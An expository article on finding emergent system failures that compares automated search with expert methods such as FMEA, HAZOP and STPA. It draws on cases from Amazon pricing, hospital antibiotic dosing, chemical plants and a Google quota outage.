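# Finding emergent failures: automated search compared with expert hazard analysis

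## Emergent failures and the two ways of looking for them

An emergent failure arises from interactions among the parts of a system, each of which may be working as designed. Engineers have two broad ways of looking for such failures before they do damage. In automated search, a program generates test conditions, runs the system under them and uses the results to choose further tests. In hazard analysis, people reason in a structured way about how the system could cause harm. It is hard to establish which method finds more, mainly because nobody has a complete list of the failures a system contains.

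A case from online bookselling illustrates an emergent failure. In April 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen's lab at Berkeley wanted a copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on genetics, and found two Amazon sellers asking more than a million dollars each. Eisen followed the prices for over a week, and Techdirt's *The Infinite Loop Of Algorithmic Pricing On Amazon* (2011) reprints the explanation. Once a day one seller, profnath, set its price to 0.9983 times the price of the other, bordeebook. Some hours later bordeebook raised its price to 1.270589 times profnath's.

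Each rule makes sense alone. Profnath wanted to be very slightly cheaper than its rival. Bordeebook probably had no copy and needed enough margin to buy one from profnath if an order came in. Mike Masnick of Techdirt passed on this theory about bordeebook in the comments, and nobody seems to have confirmed it. Together, the two rules multiply the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, every day, which doubles it roughly every three days. *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (Anderson, 2011) reports that the price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on April 18, when profnath noticed and went back to $106.23. Bordeebook promptly followed with $134.97. Five days later the price was up to $237.19. At 1.268 a day, it takes about 51 days to get from $134.97 back to the peak.

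A programmer who inspected either seller's code would find no bug. The spiral happens whenever the product of the two multipliers is greater than one, and that product appears in neither program.

### Failures, hazards and rarity

Engineers use the word "failure" in two senses. In the narrow sense, a component has stopped doing what its specification requires, and in that sense nothing failed on Amazon. In the wide sense, a failure is any behavior of the whole system that its owners or users find unacceptable. Only the wide sense is of much use for emergent failures. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a case from Washington state in which it is hard to name a part of the car that failed. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. Cars parked on a ferry move with their engines off, so the device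 disabled them. Nobody could drive them ashore, and the ferry system stood still until enough tow trucks arrived.

A failure mode is a kind of failure whose instances share a cause or pattern. Leveson and Thomas define a hazard, by contrast, as a state of the system that will lead to a loss under some worst-case set of outside conditions. In a nuclear plant, the release of radioactive material is a hazard because engineers can do something about it; the wind and the nearby city are outside conditions that may turn the release into deaths. Some hazards involve no broken parts, such as a car going too fast for an icy road, and some faults are usually harmless, such as an engine that has lost a little power.

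A failure can also be emergent or rare without being both, though the two are easy to confuse. The price spiral was emergent but happened every day, and the rental cars would have locked on any crossing. A part that wears out once in ten million hours is a rare failure but not an emergent one.

Amazon's cloud outage of October 2025 involved both a software defect and an unlucky interaction between programs. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains how the database service DynamoDB keeps its network addresses current. One program writes address plans, and three independent copies of another, called Enactors, apply them. An Enactor checks only once, at the start, that its plan is newer than the one in force. On the night of October 19, one Enactor was unusually delayed after making this check. Meanwhile, another Enactor applied a much newer plan and began deleting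 old ones. The slow Enactor then overwrote the new plan with its old one, which the clean-up deleted because of its age, leaving the service's regional address record empty. No Enactor could repair the record, so engineers had to, and the address information was restored more than two and a half hours later. AWS calls the cause a latent defect, so the failure did not come purely from interactions between sound parts. Checking only once was arguably a mistake, though it was harmless until two Enactors happened to overlap in exactly this way.

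The distinction matters because rarity and emergence make failures hard to find in different ways. If a failure occurs with probability *p* in each independent trial, the chance of missing it in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so a million random trials have about a 37% chance of missing a one-in-a-million failure. Testers can reduce that chance by running more trials or by steering them toward the failure. Neither helps if the test leaves out part of the system that produces the failure. Someone could run profnath's program alone for a million days without seeing a spiral, but would see it within a week of running both programs together.

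Leveson and Thomas say when it is safe to study parts separately and add up the results. The parts must operate independently and behave the same alone as in the whole, there must be no feedback loops or other indirect effects, and it must be enough to consider interactions in pairs. The two booksellers formed a feedback loop, so the approach fails for them even though their system had only two parts.

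### What an automated search needs

An automated search has four parts: a space of test conditions, a target (the system being tested, or a simulator of it), a test for failure, and a rule for choosing the next trial. In a Stanford AI Lab overview of such searches for self-driving cars and aircraft, the conditions are disturbances such as sensor noise, bad weather or the behavior of other drivers. Because these systems run over time, the program has to find a sequence of disturbances, *X* = [*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ], that ends in a failure. The number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length. With ten possible disturbances at each of twenty steps, there are 10²⁰ sequences, far too many to try them all.

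The rule for choosing trials therefore matters. It usually relies on a cost function *c*(*X*), which measures how close a trial came to failure, such as the smallest distance between two aircraft. The search can then explore near misses further instead of trials in which the aircraft stayed far apart. A rule that ignores earlier results amounts to random testing. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) covers rules from optimization, path planning, reinforcement learning and importance sampling. All of these can work as black-box testing, which uses only the target's inputs and outputs. Methods that examine the internals can give stronger guarantees, but the Stanford AI Lab notes that they do not scale to the large neural networks used in practice.

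The search can have any of three goals. The first, falsification, is to find any failing sequence. The second is more demanding: to find the most likely failing sequence, which requires a model *p*(*X*) of how probable each sequence is in real life. The third is to estimate the total probability of failure, which is the sum of *p*(*X*) over all failing sequences. The model comes from real-world data or expert knowledge, so human judgment influences automated search through the model as well as through the choice of what to vary.

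The booksellers make a simple example. The search space is all pairs of multipliers between 0.9 and 1.5, the simulator is a few lines of code that apply the two rules in turn, and a trial counts as a failure if the price grows tenfold within 30 days. Almost any search will find the spiral in seconds. But the test for failure catches only pairs whose product exceeds about 1.08. A pair with a product of 1.05 passes because its price only quadruples in a month, though that price will also climb forever. And if the programmer had simulated one seller facing a fixed market price, the failure could not have occurred in the simulator, so no rule for choosing trials could have found it.

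According to the Stanford AI Lab, it is an open question what to conclude from a search that finds no failures. For plain random testing, a rough answer is that after *n* clean trials under realistic conditions, one can be 95% confident that the probability of failure is below about 3/*n*. This simple bound no longer holds when a program steers the trials. In both cases, a clean result doesn't cover conditions that the tester left out of the search space.

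### What an expert analysis needs

Expert analysis combines a model of the system, a prompt, a team, and a stopping rule. The model may be a parts list, a flow diagram, or a map of who controls what. The prompt is a question the team asks about each element of the model in turn, so that the team doesn't just list accidents it remembers.

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team asks how each part, function or step of a system could fail and what would follow, then rates each failure's likelihood and severity. Hulse and Irshad (2022) observe in *Synthetic Fault Mode Generation for Resilience Analysis and Failure Mechanism Discovery* that the result depends heavily on what the designers already know. They consider the method most effective for redesigning an existing product with a record of faults in operation.

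A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) starts from deviations instead of broken parts. The team applies guide words such as "more" or "reverse" to each part of a process. When they apply "reverse" to a pipe, for example, they ask what could cause the flow to run backwards.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson of MIT developed, starts with a list of losses to avoid and a diagram of controllers, commands and feedback. For each command, the team asks whether harm could follow if a controller withheld it, gave it, mistimed it, or applied it for too long or too short a time. For each case that could cause harm, the team then works out why a controller might behave that way.

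Expert elicitation is a formal procedure for collecting and combining the judgments of several experts. Typically, the experts answer the same questions separately, see each other's answers and revise their own, and an analyst then combines the results. The procedure often produces probabilities or rankings, whereas the other methods produce a list of scenarios.

The choice of model and prompt affects what a team is likely to notice. One example is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that crashed on arrival at Mars in 1999. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) goes through the descent step by step. The legs deployed as planned. Sensors in the footpads picked up the vibration, which was within its design limits, and sent the computer a momentary signal, as required. The computer treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines, as specified. The lander fell the rest of the way and hit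 the ground at about 50 miles per hour.

A team could examine the legs, the sensors and the software separately and still miss this accident, because each of them worked as intended. In an STPA, the team would have to ask when the command "shut down the engines" is unsafe. One easy answer is "while the craft is still in the air", and the next question is what could make the computer register a landing too early. The illustration is persuasive, but Thomas wrote it knowing how the mission ended. A team in the 1990s would still have needed somebody who knew that deploying the legs shakes the sensors.

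That dependence on what the team knows is the main weakness of expert analysis, and a stopping rule does not fix it. An FMEA ends with the last row of the table, and a HAZOP ends when the team has applied every guide word to every part. By then the team has covered all the prompts but may still have missed some failures. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, describes the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Designers and operators believed that ethylbenzene would not react with the catalyst in the reactor, and that a runaway reaction was therefore impossible. Scientists had once shown this to be true, but the composition of the catalyst had since changed and nobody had repeated the test. A team that shared this belief would probably have missed the hazard however many guide words it applied.

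Red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail as an adversary would, falls between the two families. Human red-teamers run trials on the target, as a search program does, but they choose the next trial by judgment.

### Measuring what a method misses

The natural measure of either approach is recall, the share of existing failures that it finds:

recall = failures found ÷ failures that exist

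A team can count the failures it has found after removing false alarms, but it doesn't know how many exist in any system worth examining. If it reports 40 genuine failures, its recall is 80% if the system contains 50 and 4% if it contains 1,000, and the report would be the same in both cases.

This is a good reason to be cautious about sweeping claims. Leveson and Thomas write that in all of many evaluations, STPA found everything that traditional methods, including HAZOP, found, and much more. Even if that is right, it only gives STPA's recall relative to the other methods and doesn't establish its actual recall. In her 2026 paper, Leveson is more guarded about HAZOP in particular, acknowledging that there have been very few scientific comparisons and that the published ones have often involved inexperienced STPA teams and very simple applications.

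Researchers have four substitutes for the missing number. The first is to plant faults in the target and count how many the method finds. This gives an exact denominator, but only for faults that somebody knew how to plant, which may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Emergent failures are especially awkward to plant because the planter has to devise an interaction rather than break a part.

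Another option is to compare the analysis with later incidents. These failures are indisputably real, but they are few, and a predicted failure that has not happened yet may be a false alarm, or the conditions for it may not have occurred yet.

Agreement between independent teams can be measured without knowing the true list of failures, but teams with the same training may agree because they have the same blind spots. The overlap between two teams' lists can also be used to estimate the total number of failures, with a calculation ecologists use to count animals. If one team finds 30 failures, another finds 20, and 10 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 30 × 20 ÷ 10 = 60. Together the teams have found 40 different failures, so about 20 remain. The estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that all failures are equally easy to find. In practice, both teams tend to find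 the obvious ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimated total too low.

Finally, researchers can apply both methods to the same target. This gives the most direct comparison, since both methods have the same failures to find. But it doesn't reveal failures that both miss, and differences in skill or effort can be mistaken for differences between the methods.

Some studies combine these substitutes. Leveson describes a comparison at a fertilizer plant where a qualified team had carried out a HAZOP before start-up. A hydrogen fire later exposed a flaw that the HAZOP had missed. An STPA team that knew nothing of the fire then analyzed the same system, using only the design information available before start-up, and anticipated the causes. The STPA team was less than half the size of the HAZOP team and took less than half the time, so extra effort does not explain the result. This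 is real evidence for STPA, but because the HAZOP had already missed the incident, STPA could do no worse than tie on it. A fairer trial would also include incidents that the HAZOP had foreseen, to see whether the STPA team would have missed any.

### New instances and new failure modes

Another problem with counting failures is deciding what to count. If a search over the booksellers' multipliers reports a spiral at 1.27 and 0.9983, and then another at 1.30 and 0.99, it has found two instances of one failure mode. More such pairs would teach the sellers nothing new. If profnath also had no copy of the book, and planned to buy one from bordeebook when an order came in, a customer could pay for a book that neither seller had. That is a new failure mode, and no search over multipliers would find it, because the simulator doesn't model stock.

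The boundary between failure modes is not always so clear. If the product of the multipliers is below one, prices spiral down towards zero. This has the same cause as the upward spiral but a different effect, so it could be counted as the same failure mode or a separate one. A practical test is what would fix it. A price ceiling stops only the upward spiral, while a rule that forbids sellers to base their prices on a rival's automated price stops both. Two people may therefore reasonably group the same failures differently, depending on which fix they have in mind.

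Hulse and Irshad got many duplicates when they generated faults for a simulated rover. Their most thorough method produced about a thousand failure scenarios, which they grouped by where the rover ended up. Of these, 919 fell into a single cluster, in which the rover simply stopped near where the fault occurred. The number of scenarios therefore greatly overstates how many distinct failures the method found. The duplicates were still of some use, because the worst case in a cluster may be much worse than the typical one.

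Many reported comparisons count only instances of failure, which favors automated search. A program can generate thousands of variants of one failure overnight, whereas each line in an FMEA table describes a failure mode. Tests with planted faults can have a similar flaw. If all the faults belong to types the planter already knew, a high score shows that the method can find new instances of familiar failure modes, but not whether it can find unfamiliar modes.

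## Expert analyses checked in hospitals and chemical plants

Some of the most thorough checks on FMEA come from London, where pharmacy researchers studied how one hospital trust used two intravenous antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. Too high a dose can damage the kidneys or hearing, and too low a dose can leave the infection untreated. Staff therefore have to consider the patient's weight and kidney function, measure the level of the drug in the blood, and adjust the dose. Doctors, nurses, pharmacists and laboratory staff all take part, and one person's mistake often causes harm several steps later.

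### An FMEA, step by step

An FMEA team starts by choosing a process, usually a risky one, and recruiting people from the professions that work on it. They chart the process as steps and substeps. For each step, they list what could go wrong, why, and what would happen to the patient. They score every failure from 1 to 10 for severity, probability and detectability, and multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number (RPN) between 1 and 1,000. Finally, they recommend changes, usually starting with the failures that have the highest RPNs.

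Shebl (2010), in *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, a doctoral thesis, reproduces the worksheets of two hospital teams. This is one row from the first team's worksheet, turned on its side:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Step | Check kidney function before prescribing |
| Failure | Nobody checks it |
| Causes | No blood results available; the doctor does not know that the check is necessary |
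| Effect | Too high a dose, which may damage the kidneys or the hearing |
| Severity | 7 (between a minor and a major injury) |
| Probability | 7 (about once a month) |
| Detectability | 3 (existing checks have a high chance of catching it) |
| RPN | 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 |
| Recommendations | Pharmacists supervise all prescriptions; the hospital trains its medical staff |

The detectability scale runs backwards, so a 10 means that no existing check would catch the failure.

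Multiplying the scores is hard to defend because, as Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) point out in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, they are only ranks. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but nobody has established that it is twice as bad. In the row above, one more point of severity would add 21 to the RPN and one more point of detectability would add 49, though the team never decided that detectability should count for more than twice as much. Very different failures can also get the same RPN. On the London teams' scales, a death every three to five years scores 10 × 2 and a minor annoyance every day scores 2 × 10, so they get the same priority if they are equally easy to detect.

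### Two teams, one process

Shebl invited 70 staff members, and 14 agreed to take part. They formed two teams of seven, each with at least one senior doctor, one pharmacist and one nurse, and each team held four 90-minute meetings in 2007. Shebl and Nick Barber, a supervisor of the thesis, led both teams' meetings. They gave the teams the same ground rules and the same start and end points for the process, so that any difference in the results would come from the method or the people.

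The teams drew similar charts, and each listed 50 failures. Only 17 appeared on both lists, so each team found 34% of what the other found. Shebl describes the overlap as 17% of the combined total of 100, which understates the agreement, because two identical lists would score only 50% on that measure.

The two teams agreed even less about which failures mattered most. They gave different RPNs to all 17 shared failures. The first team scored giving the drug to the wrong patient at 12, and the second scored it at 168. The RPNs for the shared failures added up to 1,165 on one team's worksheet and 4,518 on the other's, and the teams' lists of the five most urgent failures had no items in common. If the hospital had acted on every failure with an RPN of 168 or more, it would have addressed three failures from the first team's worksheet or 34 from the second's.

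Some of the differences follow from who was on each team. The first team, which included a laboratory manager, made laboratory analysis a separate step, while the second, which had four pharmacists, included two pharmacy reviews in its chart. This is a reason to be wary of any single team's list, even if the meetings were well run.

### Estimating what both teams missed

The ecologists' calculation gives a rough estimate of how many failures neither team found. It treats the second team's list as a fair sample of all the failures in the process. The first team found 34% of that list, so its own 50 failures should be about 34% of the total:

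total ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ ÷ *m* = 50 × 50 ÷ 17 ≈ 147

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the lengths of the two lists and *m* is the number of failures on both. Together the teams found 50 + 50 − 17 = 83 different failures, so about 64 remain unfound. Because the overlap is only 17, the estimated total has a margin of error of about 40 either way from chance alone, even if the calculation's assumptions hold.

These assumptions did not hold in London. Members of both teams knew the same hospital policies, and under the ground rules they were asked to list failures they met in their daily practice. A shared background can make the estimate far too low. For example, a process might have 200 possible failures, of which 80 are familiar to anyone trained in the hospital and 120 would occur to nobody there. If each team finds a random 50 of the 80 familiar ones, they will have about 31 in common, and the formula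 gives a total of about 80. That is right for the familiar failures but leaves out the other 120.

Differences in wording, by contrast, can make the estimate too high. If two teams describe the same failure so differently that nobody matches the entries, *m* is too small. The first team's worksheet has an entry for not considering kidney function when prescribing, with an RPN of 147. The second team's has one for checking kidney function but not relating it to the prescription, with an RPN of 32, the lowest on its list. These look like the same failure, but they are not among Shebl's 17 matches. Nor are the two teams' entries for not following a treatment protocol. Counting both pairs lowers the estimate to 132, and a generous reader who found eight extra matches would get 100.

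Teams also divide failures differently. The first team had one line for not finding a doctor to write the prescription. The second had three lines for a doctor failing to write it, one for each possible basis for choosing the drug. Shebl matched the one line with all three, but someone else might have counted them differently and got a different total.

Nobody knows how large these opposite errors are, so we can't assume they cancel out. The estimate of 147 is weak evidence of the exact number of failures, but better evidence that a third team would have found quite a few more.

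### Checking the lists against the wards

Shebl and colleagues next compared the teams' work with three outside sources. Shebl had followed pharmacists on the wards for two weeks, spent two days in the laboratories, and drawn a separate process chart. Its main steps matched those in both teams' charts.

The researchers also sent the lists to the 56 people who had turned down the original invitation. Only three replied, all senior doctors. Two found no failures missing. The third, who had the first team's list, noticed that it left out taking a proper history of penicillin allergy. It also left out what was, in this doctor's experience, the most common failing, which is that staff do not record when the patient got the dose and when somebody took the blood. Without those times, a doctor can't interpret the drug level. The second team had made up for this omission by listing the problem, and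 had given it one of its five highest scores. Three replies are far too few for a measurement.

The third source was the hospital's incident database. Between January 2006 and January 2009, staff reported 52 incidents with the two drugs, and 22 of them fell within the scope of the analysis. The teams had listed the type of failure involved in 13 of these 22 incidents (59%). Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure. In the remaining two, somebody had prescribed the wrong route on the drug chart.

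It is debatable whether the teams missed the omitted doses. The first team wrote in its worksheet that a dose might be "omitted completely", but only as an effect of other failures, such as a nurse not recording the previous dose. Counting that as foresight raises the share of incidents foreseen to 20 out of 22, or 91%. The stricter count seems fairer, because the team never gave the omitted dose a line of its own and so never scored it or asked what else could cause it. However, the nine missed incidents belong to only two failure modes, so the 59% reflects how often those two occurred more than how many kinds of failure the teams overlooked.

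The reports are also a poor sample. Shebl and colleagues cite a comparison in which a hospital's reporting system picked up only about 6% of the adverse events that reviewers found in patients' records, and another study in which staff reported just 1% of prescribing errors. Both teams expected a doctor to prescribe the wrong dose about once a week, or about 150 times in three years, but the database contained only two such errors. If staff report 1% of these errors, 150 of them would produce one or two reports, so the teams' probability scores may have been right.

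Severity scores had a similar problem. Staff who file a report record the harm that happened, which in this hospital was minor or none, while an FMEA team imagines what could happen. Unsurprisingly, Shebl found no relationship between the teams' scores and those in the database, with rank correlations of −0.17 for severity and −0.09 for probability. (The 2012 paper prints 0.42 and 0.77 as the correlations, but these appear to be the p-values.) The comparison gives little reason to trust the teams' scores, but it couldn't have shown that they were wrong.

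An FMEA at a cancer center in the north-west of England covered a similar share of reported incidents. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* (Gilmore and Rowbottom, 2021) describes this analysis of the center's radiotherapy for lung cancer. One physicist drafted a list from earlier risk assessments, six colleagues scored and amended it, and the final version had 36 failure modes. Staff had reported 38 relevant incidents in two years, and 25 of them (66%) matched something on the list. However, the entries were broad, which made them easier to match. For example, anything that could make a planner produce an undeliverable treatment plan counted as one failure mode.

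Of the two hospitals' 22 misses, 18 involved something that happened late, at the wrong time or not at all. At the cancer center, six of the 13 unforeseen incidents were delays, three were problems with appointment times, and two were failures to take a weekly image. The London misses included seven omitted doses. The numbers are small, but they suggest that people who look through a list of steps more readily imagine somebody doing a step badly than nobody doing it.

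### A HAZOP on one pipe

HAZOP addresses that blind spot with the guide word "no". A team that applied "no" to "the nurse gives the dose" would immediately consider an omitted dose. According to Ladkin's *Ontological Analysis* (2005), a division of the British chemical company ICI developed the method in 1963. It is still used mainly in chemical plants.

A HAZOP team includes people from several disciplines and has an independent leader who knows the method. They work from finished engineering drawings and take one section of the plant at a time. Suppose that the section is a pipe that carries cooling water to the jacket around a reactor, and that the reaction inside gives off heat. The team first states what the designer intended, say ten tonnes of water an hour at 15°C. Then they combine guide words with flow, temperature, pressure and so on. For each deviation they look for causes and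 consequences, note the existing safeguards, and decide whether somebody needs to act. A few lines of the worksheet for this imaginary pipe might look like this:

| Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence | Safeguard | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flow | The pump stops, or somebody leaves a valve shut | The reactor overheats and may burst | High-temperature alarm | Add a backup pump that starts by itself |
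| More flow | The control valve sticks open | The reaction slows, and unreacted material builds up and may later react all at once | None | Add a low-temperature alarm |
| Reverse flow | The jacket wall leaks while the pump is off | Chemicals enter the cooling-water supply | None | Fit a non-return valve |
| Other than water | Air stays in the pipe after maintenance | Part of the reactor gets no cooling | Operators vent the pipe | Check that the restart procedure includes venting |

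When the team runs out of combinations, they move on to the next section.

According to *Hazard and Operability Study of Offshore Installations*, by Rushton, Gowers and colleagues, the guide words produce a nearly complete list of deviations. But a team may still fail to think of a cause or consequence of one of them, particularly if its members share a false belief like the one at Moerdijk. The procedure gives teams more than one chance to spot a problem. A blocked pipe, for example, will come up as "no flow" in one section and again as "more pressure" in the section before it. Rushton and colleagues see this repetition as a strength but also as tedious, and bored people suggest fewer causes.

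### What later accidents can show

On completeness, Ladkin asks, "Have you thought of everything?" and, if so, "how do you know?" Ladkin thinks analysts cannot answer these questions using either HAZOP or FMEA. In *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition*, Cameron, Mannan and colleagues (2017) agree that neither method guarantees completeness, and they call hazard identification the weakest link in risk assessment.

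Accidents offer a partial answer, because investigators can check whether the earlier analysis had predicted them. Park, Pasman and Rogers (2018), in *Does a HAZOP reveal to us all the hazards*, write that in studies of this kind, analysts had commonly identified only half of the important scenarios. In their abstract, they don't name the studies or explain which accidents were covered or what made a scenario important. The figure is therefore an informed summary by specialists, not a measurement of HAZOP's recall.

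An early report from Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses* (Taylor, 1981), followed a single chemical plant through construction and operation instead of collecting accidents. It examined how complete a risk analysis procedure was in practice. Taylor wanted analysts to know which types of hazard they had found and which they had yet to investigate. This would arguably help an engineer more than a single percentage, because it would show where to look next.

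Even a well-documented figure of one half would be hard to interpret, because accidents are a biased sample of hazards. Engineers usually act on the hazards a team foresees, so those hazards cause fewer accidents. Suppose a plant has 100 equally dangerous scenarios, the team foresees 90 of them, and the engineers' fixes make each of those 90 ten times less likely. The foreseen scenarios will then cause about nine accidents for every ten caused by the missed ones. An investigator who reviewed the accidents would conclude that the team had foreseen 9 out of 19, or 47%, when its actual recall was 90%. The London antibiotic figures are largely free of this bias, because Shebl's project did not put the teams' recommendations into practice.

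At the optimistic end, The Chemical Engineer's *How to Assess Hazards* assumes "for the sake of argument" that each study finds 95% of hazardous events. The article argues for repeating the study at several stages of a project. Two independent studies would together miss only one event in 400, but studies by people with the same background are not independent.

### Blaming the misses on poor practice

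People who run HAZOPs professionally tend to blame missed hazards on HAZOPs that were done badly. Feltoe (2013), in *HAZOP failure*, lists many things that go wrong, including tired teams, untrained leaders, bosses who intimidate everybody else, and designers who answer every question with "that can't happen". In Feltoe's experience, two common problems are too little time and designs that nobody has properly reviewed before the HAZOP starts. Feltoe offers no data, but the advice is specific enough to be believable.

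A related complaint is that teams leave out dangerous activities. Rushton and colleagues surveyed ten offshore oil and gas operators and found that they varied in how far they examined start-up, shutdown and maintenance separately from normal running. These activities are likely to be more hazardous than normal operation, and the researchers considered some companies' procedures for examining them deficient. In some companies, the person in charge of a project also decided whether a modification needed a HAZOP at all.

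This defense is sensible, but it can easily become impossible to refute. If a HAZOP fails to predict an accident, somebody can always blame a meeting that was too short or a leader who lacked experience. *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball*, by Rae, Alexander and McDermid, discusses the same defense in quantitative risk assessment, where defenders distinguish misused analyses from correct ones. The paper argues that this distinction is useful only if there are robust ways to identify the flaws in an individual analysis.

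For HAZOP, a fair test would require an assessor to grade each study before anyone knew what it had missed. The assessor could note the hours spent on each section, the leader's training, and whether the team had covered start-up and shutdown. If the highly graded studies missed as large a share of incidents as the others, the practitioners would be wrong. The main obstacle is incomplete records. Some of the ten offshore companies recorded only the items that led to an action. Nobody can tell from such a record whether the team discussed start-up and saw no problem or never discussed it. Rushton and colleagues concluded that incomplete records substantially undermine any attempt to check the quality of HAZOPs.

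The part of the defense that concerns scope is easier to test, since a team's scope is usually written down. No such test of HAZOP seems to exist, but the London antibiotic data allow one for FMEA. Shebl gives a breakdown of all 52 incident reports, in which the number of matches differs by one from that in the 2012 paper. Seven reports did not specify the antibiotic. The other 45 divide as follows:

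| Incidents | Number |
|---|---|
| Within the scope, and on a team's list | 14 |
| Within the scope, but on neither list | 9 |
| Outside the scope | 22 |

The largest group outside the scope was 14 incidents with continuous infusions of vancomycin, which the hospital used in intensive care. Both teams had agreed to leave out intensive care and kidney patients because these patients need special dosing. That was reasonable, but it means that scope explains 22 of the 31 incidents that the lists did not cover. The practitioners are mostly right in this case. Scope does not explain the seven omitted doses, however, because giving the drug was a main step on both teams' charts.

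### Analyses that nobody checks or finishes

Such checks are rare. Hospitals had been using FMEA since the early 1990s, yet Shebl and colleagues described their 2012 paper as the first to evaluate its validity in health care. Other industries do not seem to do much better. *Validation in Risk and Hazard Analysis in Safety-Critical Industries*, a thesis from Dalhousie University, reports that researchers do not commonly validate their hazard analyses and that practitioners find validation difficult because they lack clear guidance.

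The cost of the analysis is probably one reason. Westgard (2012), in *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?*, reports that Franklin, Shebl and Barber calculated from published examples that an average health care FMEA takes eight people eight 90-minute meetings, or 96 hours of staff time. Few hospitals will want to pay for that twice to compare two lists. The cancer center needed only about 30 hours, partly because one person had drafted the list beforehand.

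Even short analyses often don't get done. Färlin-Helin, Narsakka and colleagues (*Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, 2026) introduced the method to the children's department of a Finnish university hospital in 2024. Over six months, staff proposed 19 topics and completed eight FMEAs. Seven of the other 11 weren't done because the participants had no time. In three others, the person responsible for the process didn't think an FMEA was necessary, and one unit was interested but could not identify a suitable process.

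The eight teams found 59 failure modes, or about seven each, while the London teams found 50 each. Each of the eight teams had three to six members, including the researcher who led it, and met for two to four hours in total. The eight analyses together took about 100 hours of staff time, roughly as much as one average FMEA in the published literature. Lack of time was the main obstacle even for this very light version of the method.

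Studies of recall leave out the processes that nobody analyzed, because they start with a finished analysis. If a department analyzes 8 of its 19 processes, and each analysis covers 59% of later incidents, as in London, it has foreseen only about a quarter of the incidents across all 19. This assumes that every process produces the same number of incidents, which is unlikely. A department that picked its eight most dangerous processes would do better, but in Finland the choice depended largely on which staff had time for the meetings.

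## Google engineers search their services for unsafe control

In 2021 a program at Google cut the computing capacity of a service that still needed it, which led to a significant outage. Google sets quotas for how much capacity many of its internal services may use. The program, called the quota rightsizer, compares each service's quota with its actual use and lowers the quota of any service that consistently uses less. The rightsizer received a wrong figure for a critical service and calculated a quota far below what the service was using. The system held the cut for several weeks so that somebody could stop it, but it didn't notify anyone, and the cut took effect.

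Tim Falzone and Ben Treynor Sloss of Google describe the incident in *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (2024), an article for USENIX, an association of computing researchers and engineers. SRE, or site reliability engineering, is the work of keeping large online services running. Falzone and Sloss use the outage to explain why Google has adopted STPA for systems made entirely of software. Engineers had mostly applied the method to physical systems such as aircraft.

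### Accidents as a control problem

Google's engineers have usually explained an outage as a chain of events and looked for one they could prevent. Falzone and Treynor Sloss point out that the start of the chain is arbitrary. One could say the quota outage began when the cut took effect, when the usage figure went wrong, or when somebody first decided to automate quotas. Preventing one event also leaves in place whatever might cause a similar chain elsewhere.

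STPA rests on a different theory of accidents called STAMP (system-theoretic accident model and processes), which Leveson developed in the early 2000s. In this theory, accidents happen when control over a system is inadequate. A controller may be a person or a program. According to the USENIX article, it needs a goal, a way to act on the process it controls, a model of that process, and a way to observe it through feedback. The rightsizer had a sensible goal and could change quotas, but its model of the service was wrong. A controller with a wrong model can do what its designers intended and still cause an accident, as the Mars Polar Lander's computer did when it registered a landing in mid-air.

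### The four steps, applied to the quota cut

The team first lists the losses that the system's owners will not accept, without mentioning causes. *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice* (Thomas, Klein and Holthaus, 2026), a workshop for engineers, gives loss of revenue and loss of brand trust as examples. The team then names the hazards that could lead to those losses.

Falzone and Treynor Sloss count the quota system as hazardous for the whole period in which the wrong cut was pending. Defining the hazard as "a service has, or is due to get, less capacity than it needs" would cover that period and give engineers several weeks to act. The more obvious definition, "a critical service has less capacity than it needs", applies only once the cut takes effect, which leaves almost no time before the outage.

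Analysts next draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. The rightsizer sends the command "reduce quota" to the quota system and gets back a figure for current use. Engineers sit above the rightsizer and can stop a pending cut, but they get no feedback about pending cuts. Analysts can see this gap in the diagram without having a particular accident in mind.

Software engineers more often draw dataflow diagrams, which show how data moves between programs but don't distinguish commands from feedback. These can have more than 100 boxes. Holthaus says in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* that a typical control structure for a Google system has 10 to 15. In one real case, a four-box diagram was enough to show that a controller lacked the information it needed for its decisions.

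In the third step, the team takes each command through the four ways in which it could be unsafe:

| Problem with the command | Example for "reduce quota" |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | The rightsizer leaves a large unused quota in place while another service runs short |
| The controller gives it when it is unsafe | The rightsizer reduces a quota below what the service needs |
| Wrong time or order | The rightsizer reduces a quota just before a planned rise in traffic |
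| Stops too soon or lasts too long | The rightsizer keeps reducing a quota in stages after use has begun to rise |

Only the example of a quota below what the service needs comes from the USENIX article; the others are illustrations. The team can turn each entry into a safety requirement. For the quota example, the requirement is that the rightsizer must not reduce a quota below what the service currently needs. Because of the delay, a cut that was right when the rightsizer calculated it may violate this requirement by the time it takes effect, even if all the feedback was accurate.

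Finally, the team builds loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe command could come about. Thomas and colleagues sort them into four classes, shown here with examples for the quota system:

- **Controller:** The usage figure is correct, but the rightsizer mistakes a quiet holiday period for a lasting drop.
- **Feedback:** The usage figure is too low.
- **Control path:** The rightsizer tries to cancel a cut, but the quota system never receives the message.
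- **Controlled process:** The quota system receives the right command and applies it to the wrong service.

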